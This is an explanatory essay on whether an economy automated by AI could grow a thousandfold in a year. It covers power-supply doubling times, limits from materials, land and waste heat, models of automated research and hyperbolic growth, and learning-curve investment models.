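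In all four of Binder's designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, the power supply doubles in 9 to 23 days once factories and delays are included, which is fast enough for thousandfold annual growth. With today's kinds of factory, growth is only just fast enough, and its rate of 7.8 per year leaves out delays. By the lag equation, an average delay of more than about six days would push the rate below the 6.9 needed for thousandfold growth.

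These limits apply to power alone, and the economy as a whole could grow much more slowly. In Binder's figures for present technology, for example, oil and gas extraction is the slowest industry at reproducing itself in the economy that still uses fossil fuels, with a limit of 9 per year. Every industry taken alone could therefore grow more than a thousandfold in a year. Together, they can grow at only 1.15 per year, which roughly triples output. The combined rate is lower because an economy has to expand all its industries at once, and the limit for each industry leaves out the capital tied up in the others.

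Making energy free would raise the 1.15 only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow an advanced economy much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from physical principles. His power system removes one obstacle to thousandfold growth, but he hasn't shown that the rest of the economy could grow as fast.

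Nanotechnology might make growth faster still. The fastest algae double every couple of hours using only sunlight and simple nutrients, but they can't generate electricity, build large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need the same batteries and cables as larger ones, so Binder thinks they would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. People often predict that such machines will arrive within a few years of AI taking over AI research. Denain and Ho (2026) argue in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people who make such predictions should think harder about what building the machines would take.

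### What would run out first?

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 5.7 × 10²⁰ joules a year. If the economy grew a thousandfold in a year, and its use of energy and materials rose in step with output, it would reach a series of limits within the year. The table combines Binder's resource estimates with times calculated here at that pace. The rows for iodine, tin and land assume that his solar design supplies all the power.

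| Output compared with the start | Time taken | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 times | 5–10 weeks | Recoverable oil runs low |
| 5.6 times | 3 months | Panels need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain |
| 10 times | 4 months | Copper ore approaches the lowest grade that present methods can use |
| 56 times | 7 months | The power system needs about twice the known reserves of tin and nickel |
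| 100 times | 8 months | Waste heat from non-solar power warms the Earth about as strongly as doubled carbon dioxide |
| 333 times | 10 months | Panels cover all land |
| 1,000 times | 12 months | Energy use equals a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth |

An economy could get around most of the early limits, such as oil. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Binder estimates that a third of past extraction went into building today's capital, and that doubling it would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. *The AI industrial explosion* says in its main text that oil could support roughly a fourfold expansion, but its appendix says about twofold.

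A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* pointed out that companies already turn gas and coal into oil commercially, and that oil matters less than other fossil fuels for smelting and power generation. Gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

The economy could switch to electricity, but with existing methods it would grow more slowly. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.45 per year. Nuclear power would cut it to 0.50. The same reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for reliable power. If so, the solar figure is too high. Binder's later lightweight design would more than make up for the lost growth if it worked.

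### Copper and its substitutes

Unlike fuels, metals stay in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in buildings and equipment, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly the same amount again. Miners dig the richest deposits first, so the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and they must now dig four times as much rock for the same amount of metal. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that the poorest ore in use would contain 0.37% copper in an economy twice as large, 0.25% in one five times as large and 0.15% in one ten times as large. Mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4, 2 and 3.3 times as much equipment, respectively.

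In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals instead of forming separate grains that miners can sort from crushed rock. Extracting the copper then requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Until then, the effect on growth is small, because copper mining uses little of the economy's capital. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed five times as much equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780. The same increase for oil and gas would lower it to 0.58. But his mineral estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which an economy growing a thousandfold a year would reach in four months.

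Using more abundant materials in place of scarce ones would make the supply last longer. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger than those wound with copper. Seawater contains far more iodine than known deposits on land, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. The sea floor also holds nodules rich in nickel and copper, although nobody had mined them commercially as of 2025.

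Binder concludes that copper would become a problem for his solar power system only once panels covered most of the land, but that depends on how much copper exists. The 1.5 billion tonnes of resources listed beside the design would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than a third of the land. If undiscovered deposits bring the total to 5 or 6 billion tonnes, as in his earlier estimate, there might be just enough copper to cover all the land with panels, though other uses would also need some.

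### Land, sunlight and heat

A solar economy has no substitute for land and sunlight. At a sunny site, Binder's panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Covering every continent with them would give about 6,000 terawatts, 333 times present energy use. A thousandfold increase in energy use would need three times the Earth's land area, so floating panels would have to cover most of the oceans as well.

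Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought are more optimistic about how many robots the Earth could support. They assume that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth goes to robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would support 100 trillion robots, which is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, because so few have been built. But the same 5% is only about 550 times the energy the world uses now, so the economy could grow only a few hundredfold without using energy more efficiently.

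Nuclear fission or fusion could supply power without covering the land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels add relatively little heat, since the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Other sources add new heat, as would power beamed down from space.

Present energy use, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to about 0.035 watts per square metre. A hundred times as much would be 3.5 watts, which would have about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousand times as much would add 35 watts to the average of about 240 watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square metre. A simple radiation calculation gives a further 9 °C of warming from that addition, before counting effects such as extra water vapour that would increase it.

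A second year at this pace would be impossible on Earth unless output needed far less energy. Otherwise, energy use would reach a million times today's level, about 100 times the sunlight the planet receives. To radiate that much heat away, the Earth would have to reach about 620 °C.

Efficiency could delay these limits. To fit a millionfold increase in output into 5% of the Earth's sunlight, energy use per unit of output would have to fall by a factor of about 1,800. Better ways of making iron and aluminium can't contribute much, because the best plants already use at most twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires. Thinner and lighter products could save far more, as Binder's panels do, and some valuable output, such as software, takes little material. But in the early stages energy use per dollar of output might well rise, since a fast-growing economy makes much more metal and machinery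 and far fewer services.

### Expansion into space

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, and an economy in space could radiate its heat without warming the planet. But distance adds to the production lag. A trip to another planet or the asteroids takes months or years with present rockets, and an economy that waited a year for each new machine would need a capital productivity of 6,900 to grow a thousandfold in a year. Factories that could copy themselves from local materials would avoid most of this delay once the first ones had arrived.

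The best-known plan is to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes a version that takes about three decades. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output in that time would mean doubling energy use about every eight months, which is roughly the slow end of Binder's range for existing methods.

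If the economy grew a thousandfold each year and energy use per unit of output stayed the same, within four and a half years it would need all the energy the Sun emits. Light takes more than four years to reach the next nearest star, so there would be almost no time to start using energy from other stars.

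## What does automating research add?

Binder's plastic solar panels and lightweight smelters exist only as designs. Under full automation, machines would also do the work of developing them. Existing methods allow a growth rate of roughly 0.6 per year, and growing a thousandfold in a year takes a rate of about 6.9. If owners reinvest everything and new capital starts work at once, capital productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 11.5. With a production lag of one month the factor is about 20, and with six months it is about 360. How soon research could deliver such improvements depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

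### Why research needs more and more researchers

Most models of automated research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form that Trammell and Korinek use, it is

g_A = c × L^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, g_A is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much research speeds up when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 1.4, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder ideas get to find as technology improves. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to an eighth for the same number of researchers.

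For technology to grow at a constant rate, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. That means λ times the growth rate of researchers must equal β times the growth rate of technology, so

g_A = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek put it at about one third for the economy as a whole, based on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. If the number stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

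In what economists call semi-endogenous growth, research produces new technology, but the long-run pace of technological progress depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Saving more or moving a larger share of people into research mainly raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds for one model of this type.

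Virtual researchers could multiply much faster than people. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If research effort kept doubling at that pace, technology would improve by about 32% a year. An 11.5-fold improvement would still take almost nine years.

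### When output buys the research

A ten-month doubling time is only a recent trend in chip sales. In a fully automated economy, growth itself would pay for more research, and better technology would raise growth. Trammell and Korinek describe this loop with two equations:

Y = A × K^α

g_A = c × K^λ / A^β

Machines now do the research, so K replaces L in the idea equation. If owners always reinvest the same share of output, capital stays roughly proportional to output. Putting K in place of Y in the first equation gives K ∝ A × K^α (the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"), and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). The second equation then becomes

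g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, every improvement in technology makes technology grow faster still. The growth rate therefore keeps rising if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, which is the same as

α + λ/β > 1

With λ/β at 0.32, the figure given earlier as "about one third", α must be above 0.68 to meet the condition. Today α is about one third, so the loop is too weak. Fully automating production raises α to 1, which meets the condition as long as the returns to research are above zero.

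If an economy doubles all its factories and machines, it doubles its output. If it also doubles its research effort, technology eventually improves by 25% (2^0.32), so output rises 2.5-fold. Because output has grown more than inputs, the economy can expand by a larger percentage next time. This is called hyperbolic growth. The growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

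In their Epoch AI review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) single out labour as the input hardest to scale up and derive the same condition. They call it moderately strong evidence for explosive growth, partly because semi-endogenous models fit the broad history of growth fairly well. But they also think institutions may matter more to growth than these models allow, and that any such forecast takes the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

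This is a judgement about growth of 30%. The condition only establishes that the growth rate rises, so an economy could meet it and still take a very long time to raise its growth rate from 0.6 to 6.9.

### Production, research or both

The table gives Trammell and Korinek's main results for an economy without scarce natural resources.

| What machines do | Further assumption | What happens to growth |
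|---|---|---|
| Production only | Technology improves at a steady rate | The growth rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Research only | λ is below β | Growth is somewhat faster, but still depends on population growth |
| Research only | λ is above β | Hyperbolic growth |
| Both | Ideas get harder to find at a constant β | Hyperbolic growth |
| Both | Technology can only improve at a steady rate | The growth rate rises by the same percentage every year |

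If production is automated but research is not, growth reaches a thousandfold a year very slowly at best. Suppose growth starts at 0.6 per year and people keep improving technology by 2% a year. The growth rate then also rises by 2% a year, and takes about 122 years to reach 6.9, the rate at which the economy grows a thousandfold in a year. Long before then, the economy would need more energy than the Sun gives off. If land and other natural resources keep a fixed 5% share of income, growth instead settles at 20 times the rate of technological improvement, or 0.4 per year in this example.

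When only research is automated, production still depends on human labour, so technology has to sustain the loop by itself. That requires λ to be greater than β. With λ/β at one third, the long-run effect is small. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. Technology would grow faster than this at first, while capital flowed into research, and Trammell and Korinek point out that automated research might find a way to automate production too during this period.

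The ratio may be higher for machines than for people. Bloom's estimate comes from a period when a growing share of the population worked in research, which may have lowered the average researcher's ability. Firms could avoid this by copying their best AI system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that corrects for the change in ability and puts the ratio at 0.6. One large AI system might also waste less effort than thousands of people who can communicate only by talking and writing.

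Returns also vary widely between industries. Computer chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it, a ratio of 5. For AI software the ratio seems to be around 1 or a little higher. An economy whose progress depended only on chips would pass the threshold easily. But improving a solar factory also requires advances in chemistry, metallurgy and construction, where the ratio may be closer to the economy-wide ratio of a third.

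Trammell and Korinek also give a reason automated research might not speed up growth at all. A firm pays for research because it can profit from an invention until someone improves on it. If improvements arrived every week, few inventions would have time to earn back their cost, and firms would do less research. This argument applies to private firms selling inventions to one another, but a government, or a company that owned a whole chain of factories, would benefit from better methods even if those methods were soon surpassed.

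### A growth rate that runs to infinity

Hyperbolic growth is easiest to follow in an equation with output as its only variable:

dY/dt = c × Y^(1+ε)

The left side is the speed at which output rises, and ε (epsilon) is a positive number. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = c × Y^ε. If output starts at 1 with a growth rate of 0.6 per year, c is 0.6.

The growth rate has to rise 11.5-fold to reach 6.9, so Y^ε has to reach 11.5. That requires output to rise by a factor of 11.5², or about 130, if ε is 0.5, and by 11.5⁴, or about 17,000, if ε is 0.25.

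In the equation, 1/g falls by exactly ε every year. It starts at 1/0.6, or 1.67, and has to fall to 1/6.9, or 0.14. The difference is 1.52, so this takes 1.52/ε years. When 1/g reaches zero, growth and output are infinite.

| ε | Years until the rate reaches 6.9 | Output by then | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 130 times the start | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 17,000 times | 6.7 |
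| 0.01 | 152 | 10¹⁰⁶ times | 167 |

Growth speeds up so sharply near the end that a year of thousandfold growth can begin well before the growth rate reaches 6.9 per year. With ε at 0.5, it begins after 2.3 years, when output is ten times its starting level and growing at only 1.9 per year.

Such results are not evidence that an economy could grow a thousandfold in a year, because the equation guarantees such a year for any positive ε. Its growth rate rises without limit as the date of infinite output approaches. In the last row of the table, ε is 0.01, which means that growth hardly responds to the size of the economy. The equation still produces a thousandfold year, but only after output has grown by a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a modeller who chooses this equation, the only open questions are when thousandfold growth arrives and whether the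 equation still describes the economy by then.

Energy is one possible limit on this growth. If energy use rises in step with output, a 130-fold rise in output would fit within the sunlight that falls on land, but a 17,000-fold rise would need nearly twice the sunlight that reaches the whole Earth.

So the size of ε matters a great deal, and the research exponents give a rough value for it. With production fully automated, Y = A × K, so capital grows at a rate proportional to A. On a path where all the growth rates rise together, technology's growth rate is also proportional to A. If a fixed share of output pays for research, technology's growth rate is proportional to Y^λ / A^β as well. The two agree only if A is proportional to Y^(λ/(1+β)), which makes

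ε = λ / (1 + β)

If λ is 1 and β is 3, which matches the economy-wide ratio of one third, ε is 0.25. With the same λ, ε is 0.5 only if β is 1, which is closer to the returns in AI software. But the estimates give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the ratio is still one third, but ε falls to 0.2 and output has to rise about 200,000-fold.

The six-year example also assumes that technology is improving by about 15% a year from the first day, because on that path technology grows at a quarter of the rate of output. If technology instead starts out improving by 1% a year, with the same exponents, a step-by-step calculation shows that the growth rate of output takes nearly nine years to reach 6.9, and output rises roughly 100,000-fold in that time.

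### How much depends on the choice of equation?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the same kind of equation as a model of AI systems that improve AI. He finds that the prediction of reaching infinity at a finite date depends on two convenient assumptions.

The prediction that growth reaches infinity depends on two assumptions. The first is that the growth rate rises as a power of size, such as Y^0.25. If it rises with the logarithm of size instead, growth still speeds up forever but never reaches infinity. The second is that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, somebody has to build the improved system before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and it plays the same role in research as the production lag does in building factories.

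A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why the generation time matters. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. But this requires infinitely many generations of chips, with later ones arriving a fraction of a second apart. If every generation takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number fit into four years and computer speed stays finite.

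Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but not thousandfold growth. In one of his examples, a measure of AI capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite, but in the eighth month its growth rate would pass 78% a month, the pace of thousandfold annual growth.

Ord expects the generation time to fall to some minimum, after which each loop improves the system by a similar percentage. Growth then levels off at a constant rate until it meets some ceiling. For the economy to grow a thousandfold in a year, a rate of 6.9, each loop would have to improve the system by 14% if it took a week, 78% if it took a month, and more than fivefold if it took three months. AI systems can rewrite their own software tools within seconds, while a new generation of chipmaking machines has taken decades to develop.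 Ord thinks the very short loops would quickly run out of improvements unless the slower ones kept up.

### Several kinds of research at once

Advances in one field of research can speed up research in others. Faster chips speed up software research, better software improves chip design, and both might help engineers who work on batteries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. A second, economic feedback loop arises because higher output pays for more research. Growth speeds up without limit if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

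The exact condition for accelerating growth resembles the one for the self-reproduction rate. A table lists how strongly each kind of technology or capital speeds up the growth of every other kind, and growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition this way for AI research.

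An example with two fields, calculated here from the returns given above, shows how the loops add up. Suppose machines do a share f of the tasks in both chip research and AI software research. A 1% rise in the number of effective machine researchers then raises total research effort by f%. With returns of 5 for chips and 1 for software, chips eventually become 5f% more efficient and software f% more efficient, which together allow 6f% more machine researchers. The loop accelerates if this increase is larger than the original 1%, so f has to be above one sixth, or about 17%. Letting a growing economy buy more computers lowers the threshold slightly, to about 15%.

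Most of the effect comes from chips. Automating 20% of chip research would be enough on its own to reach the threshold, while software research alone would have to be fully automated. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* ranks the loops in the same order, giving software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, better chip technology about 65%, and simply producing more chips about 80%. These odds draw on mathematical work by two of the researchers behind the innovation network, so they aren't an independent check. They also concern progress in AI, so they give little indication of how fast the rest of the economy would grow.

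In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines take over all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. The equations then reach infinity within six years. For the reasons above, any simulation that reaches infinity must first pass through a year of thousandfold growth. The simulation is useful because it shows that the feedback loops can start with little automation outside software.

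The low thresholds depend on how well machines can substitute for scarce human researchers. The example with two fields uses a Cobb-Douglas function for research, so enough machine work on the automated 17% of tasks can compensate for scarce human work on the other 83%. If research requires every task to be done, the human tasks soon limit progress, however many machines work on the rest. Davidson and colleagues also analyse a version with such bottlenecks. They find that growth still explodes if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, but reaching a low threshold is no longer sufficient. Full automation removes this bottleneck because no human tasks remain, though there could be others.

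### Falling returns

The most direct evidence on whether these loops already work comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI progress must speed up AI research for the loop to sustain itself without more chips or staff. They measure AI capability on an Epoch AI index, where a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points. They assume that training efficiency rises in proportion to research inputs, because both have been roughly tripling each year. Research productivity therefore has to rise about 15% for every point gained. They estimate that it has risen about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared, so the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, though it has been strengthening.

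The conclusion is sensitive to how fast training efficiency and research inputs are growing. They assume training efficiency improves threefold a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the returns to research are about 2 and the threshold drops to roughly 7%, below the current 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, returns are lower than they assume and the threshold is higher.

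Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research may not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve AI from the broad abilities that raise output. AI systems might become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, and improve much less at running a mine. Thousandfold annual growth needs better physical machines, such as lighter lathes, which a faster training method doesn't provide.

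Returns could also get worse as technology advances. All the derivations above keep β constant, so each doubling of technology is harder than the last by the same factor. Trammell and Korinek note that if the world contains only a finite number of useful technologies, β must eventually rise without limit and technology must stop improving. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* describes another possibility, in which growth swings up and down because innovation collapses when ideas become too hard to find and recovers only after some knowledge has been lost.

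### Experiments that take time

More researchers can't always get an answer sooner. An engineer who wants to know whether a furnace lining survives three months of heat may have to heat it for three months, and a chip designer has to wait for the factory to make the chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the related point that AI software research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, both of which may grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

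Waiting for experiments lowers λ in the research equation because extra researchers have less to do. Trammell and Korinek also consider an extreme case in which technology has a maximum growth rate that no amount of research effort can raise. The economy's growth rate then climbs steadily, as in the last row of their results, and the level of that maximum becomes very important.

Suppose again that growth starts at 0.6 per year and rises in proportion to technology. If technology can improve by at most 30% a year, the 11.5-fold improvement takes a little over nine years. By then the capital stock would be about 27 billion times its original size and would need more energy than the Earth could supply. For the improvement to be complete before the capital stock has grown a thousandfold, technology has to improve by a factor of about 2.5 every year for 2.7 years. At its fastest, chip efficiency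 doubled roughly every 18 months, a factor of about 1.6 per year. An automated economy would have to improve much faster than that, not only in chips but also in smelting, construction and machine tools.

Some tests would be shorter, because engineers wouldn't have to prove that a solar panel built to last one year could survive for 25. They could also test thousands of variants side by side, simulate the obvious failures and build factories before the tests finished, accepting that some of the factories would have to be scrapped. Trammell and Korinek suggest that better technology might raise the maximum speed of research itself, but they consider the size of the increase speculative.

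### Ceilings on technology

In hyperbolic equations, technology can improve forever, but thousandfold annual growth needs only an 11.5-fold improvement in capital productivity, or about 20-fold with a one-month lag. A lower ceiling on productivity would prevent growth that fast. For example, if capital productivity could rise only fivefold, growth would level off at a rate of 3 per year however many researchers the economy employed, and output would multiply by 20 each year.

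Technologies differ greatly in how much they can still improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum possible energy, so they can cut their use by only about half. If AI speeds up several such improvements at once, growth will be faster only until they run out.

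Power supply seems to have more room to improve, since Binder's lightweight solar system could grow about 25 times as fast as present solar power. There is no comparable estimate for robots or chips. If either could improve only fivefold, the economy would have to manage with fewer of them or grow more slowly than its power supply allowed.

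## What does a simple investment model assume?

In the research models, capital productivity rises because researchers find better designs. A simpler model assumes that machines get cheaper as the economy makes more of them. This effect alone can raise growth to a thousandfold a year in under five years.

Take an economy with one kind of machine. Its owners spend a fixed share of output on new machines, which start work at once and are as useful as the old ones. Nothing wears out. The number of machines then grows at the rate

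g = s × v / p

where s is again the share reinvested. Capital productivity is now v/p, the value of what one machine produces in a year divided by the price of a machine. Suppose the owners reinvest everything and v/p starts at 0.6, so that output doubles roughly every year, as Binder calculates for existing methods.

The model can also include a learning curve, in which the price falls by 20% each time the number of machines doubles. The same money then buys 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many machines, so each doubling raises the growth rate by a quarter.

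| Doublings | Number of machines | Price of a machine | Growth rate (per year) | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 1.83 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 5.59 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 9 | 6.98 | 4.7 |

The first doubling takes a year and the eleventh takes 40 days. This is hyperbolic growth with an ε of 0.32, so the equation gives an infinite economy after 5.2 years. If the economy's energy use rose in step with its machines, it would use about a fifth of the sunlight reaching the Earth by the eleventh doubling.

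The example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't come from a published model. The nearest published calculation is an appendix to Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, which extends a learning curve from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. The number of robots doubles every year at first. If the doubling time falls tenfold with each 100,000-fold increase in robots, they end up doubling every few days. If it falls tenfold with each thousandfold increase, they end up doubling every few hours, and if it does so with each tenfold increase, in less than a second.

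The last result is absurd, which shows that the curve itself doesn't rule out impossible speeds. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the calculation ignores other kinds of capital. Earth has no room for a billion times as many factories and power stations.

### What "endogenous" means

Economists call a quantity endogenous if the model determines it and exogenous if the modeller sets it. In the simple model, the amount of investment is endogenous because it rises with output, so an economy with twice as many machines spends twice as much on new ones. But the share of output invested, s, is exogenous. The owners don't consider whether another machine is worth its price, so they would keep reinvesting everything even if new machines earned almost nothing.

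CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a textbook unit, explains endogenous growth with farmers who invest some of their grain as capital in order to raise future output. It adds up growth as

growth of output = exogenous growth + β × growth of capital

where β measures how strongly output responds to capital. The textbook counts learning by doing as exogenous. In the simple model, β is 1 and learning depends on how many machines the economy has built, so no growth comes from outside.

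An endogenous model does not necessarily produce fast growth. RAND used one to simulate 2025 to 2045 and found that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth.

### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the model | Growth rate of the capital stock | Years until it reaches 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
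| None | Rises 25% with each doubling | 4.7 |
| Machines never get cheaper | Stays at 0.6 | Never |
| Owners spend the same amount every year | Falls to 0.2 within five years | Never |
| Owners reinvest half of output | Starts at 0.3 | 9.9 |
| New machines take three months to start work | Starts slightly above 0.5 | 7–8 |
| Each doubling makes a machine's output worth 10% less | Rises 12.5% with each doubling | 9 |
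| Each doubling makes a machine's output worth 20% less | Stays at 0.6 | Never |

The learning curve causes the acceleration. Without it, the economy would take eleven and a half years to grow a thousandfold. The acceleration also depends on reinvestment rising with output. If owners spend the same amount every year, machines still get cheaper, but the ones added each year soon make up only a small fraction of the stock.

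The model assumes that every machine finds a use. If this fails, the fall in the value of output can cancel the gains from the learning curve. Owners gain nothing from machines that cost 20% less if their output is also worth 20% less.

Milder changes slow growth more together than separately. If owners reinvest half of output, machines take three months to start work, and each doubling makes their output worth 10% less, the growth rate takes about 25 years to reach 6.9. By then the economy would have trillions of times as many machines as it had at the start.

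### Who decides how much to invest?

Modellers can replace the fixed share with other rules. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy assumes that investment increases. Its Full Takeoff Model simulates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* classes it as an endogenous growth model because output in one period helps determine capital, computing power and automation in the next. The model takes population and general productivity as given.

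Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" and put much more money into AI once it could readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. From then on, the people and equipment in chip research grow by about 17% a year, up from 4%, and the workforce in software research grows by 25% a year, up from 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based these numbers partly on how quickly the chip industry has grown, countries expanded munitions production in wartime, and American spending on defence and space research rose after the Second World War.

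The report calls these "hacky assumptions" because the model leaves out firms' reasons for investing. Davidson told a reader that this was a significant weakness. If AI companies captured too little of the value they created, they might not be able to pay for much larger training runs, and progress would be slower than in the model.

In the median simulation, five years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, world output is doubling every 8.4 years. One year before, it is doubling every 0.7 years, or growing 2.7-fold in a year. Davidson thinks even these growth rates are too high, because the model assumes companies put new AI to use without delay.

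The growth rate assumed for investment largely determines how fast the economy can grow. If spending on machines in the simple model rose by 17% a year regardless of output, the number of machines would eventually grow at a rate of 0.25 per year, even with the learning curve. Keeping the growth rate at 6.9 per year would require spending to rise about 100-fold every year, which has no precedent in any wartime expansion.

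A third approach lets a household choose between consuming now and consuming later. The Ramsey savings rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, gives the growth rate it would choose:

g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the continuous rate of return on capital and ρ (rho) measures impatience. The exponent θ (theta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if θ is 1, or a quarter as much if θ is 2.

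The rule follows from comparing a dollar spent today with the same dollar invested for a year. The invested dollar grows to e^r dollars. But the household will be richer in a year, which reduces the value of each dollar by a factor of e^(θ × g), and impatience reduces it by another factor of e^ρ. The household has no reason to change its plan when the gain and the two losses cancel, so r = ρ + θ × g.

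At ordinary growth rates, future wealth barely affects the decision. In an economy that grows a thousandfold in a year, the household knows it will soon have a thousand times as much to spend, so it needs a very high return to give up any spending today. In the table, ρ is 0.1 and g is 6.9.

| θ | Return needed (r) | What a dollar must become in a year | Share of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
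| 1 | 7.0 | $1,100 | 99% |
| 1.35 | 9.4 | $12,000 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | $35,000 | 66% |
| 2 | 13.9 | $1.1 million | 50% |

*The AI industrial explosion* cites estimates of θ between about 1 and 2. In one survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. When Binder applies the rule to existing methods, including higher mining costs and construction delays, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year for plants that run around the clock except for maintenance. His figures fit a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1. With those values, thousandfold annual growth would be worth choosing after about 13 doublings on the learning curve instead of 11.

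Fear of political instability or catastrophe could matter more than θ in the early years because, as Binder notes, such risks would raise ρ. A household that saw a one-in-three chance each year of losing everything would have a ρ of about 0.5. At a return of 0.59, it would choose growth of only 0.06 per year.

But competition between countries could raise the saving rate. *The AI industrial explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries whose economies could each grow at 0.8 per year if they saved everything. If one does so and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its rival might therefore reinvest far more than its citizens would choose. This could bring s close to 1, but it would not raise the return on capital, which with existing methods is less than a tenth of what thousandfold annual growth needs.

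### Can the learning curve be trusted?

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The last two columns of the table show the simple model's results using those estimates.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years until growth reaches 6.9 | Capital stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 times the start |
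| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 1.5–3.8 | 12–450 times |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 3–8 | 130–200,000 times |
| Whole economy | 3 | 4.6 | 1,500 times |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 1.5–15 | 12–40 billion times |
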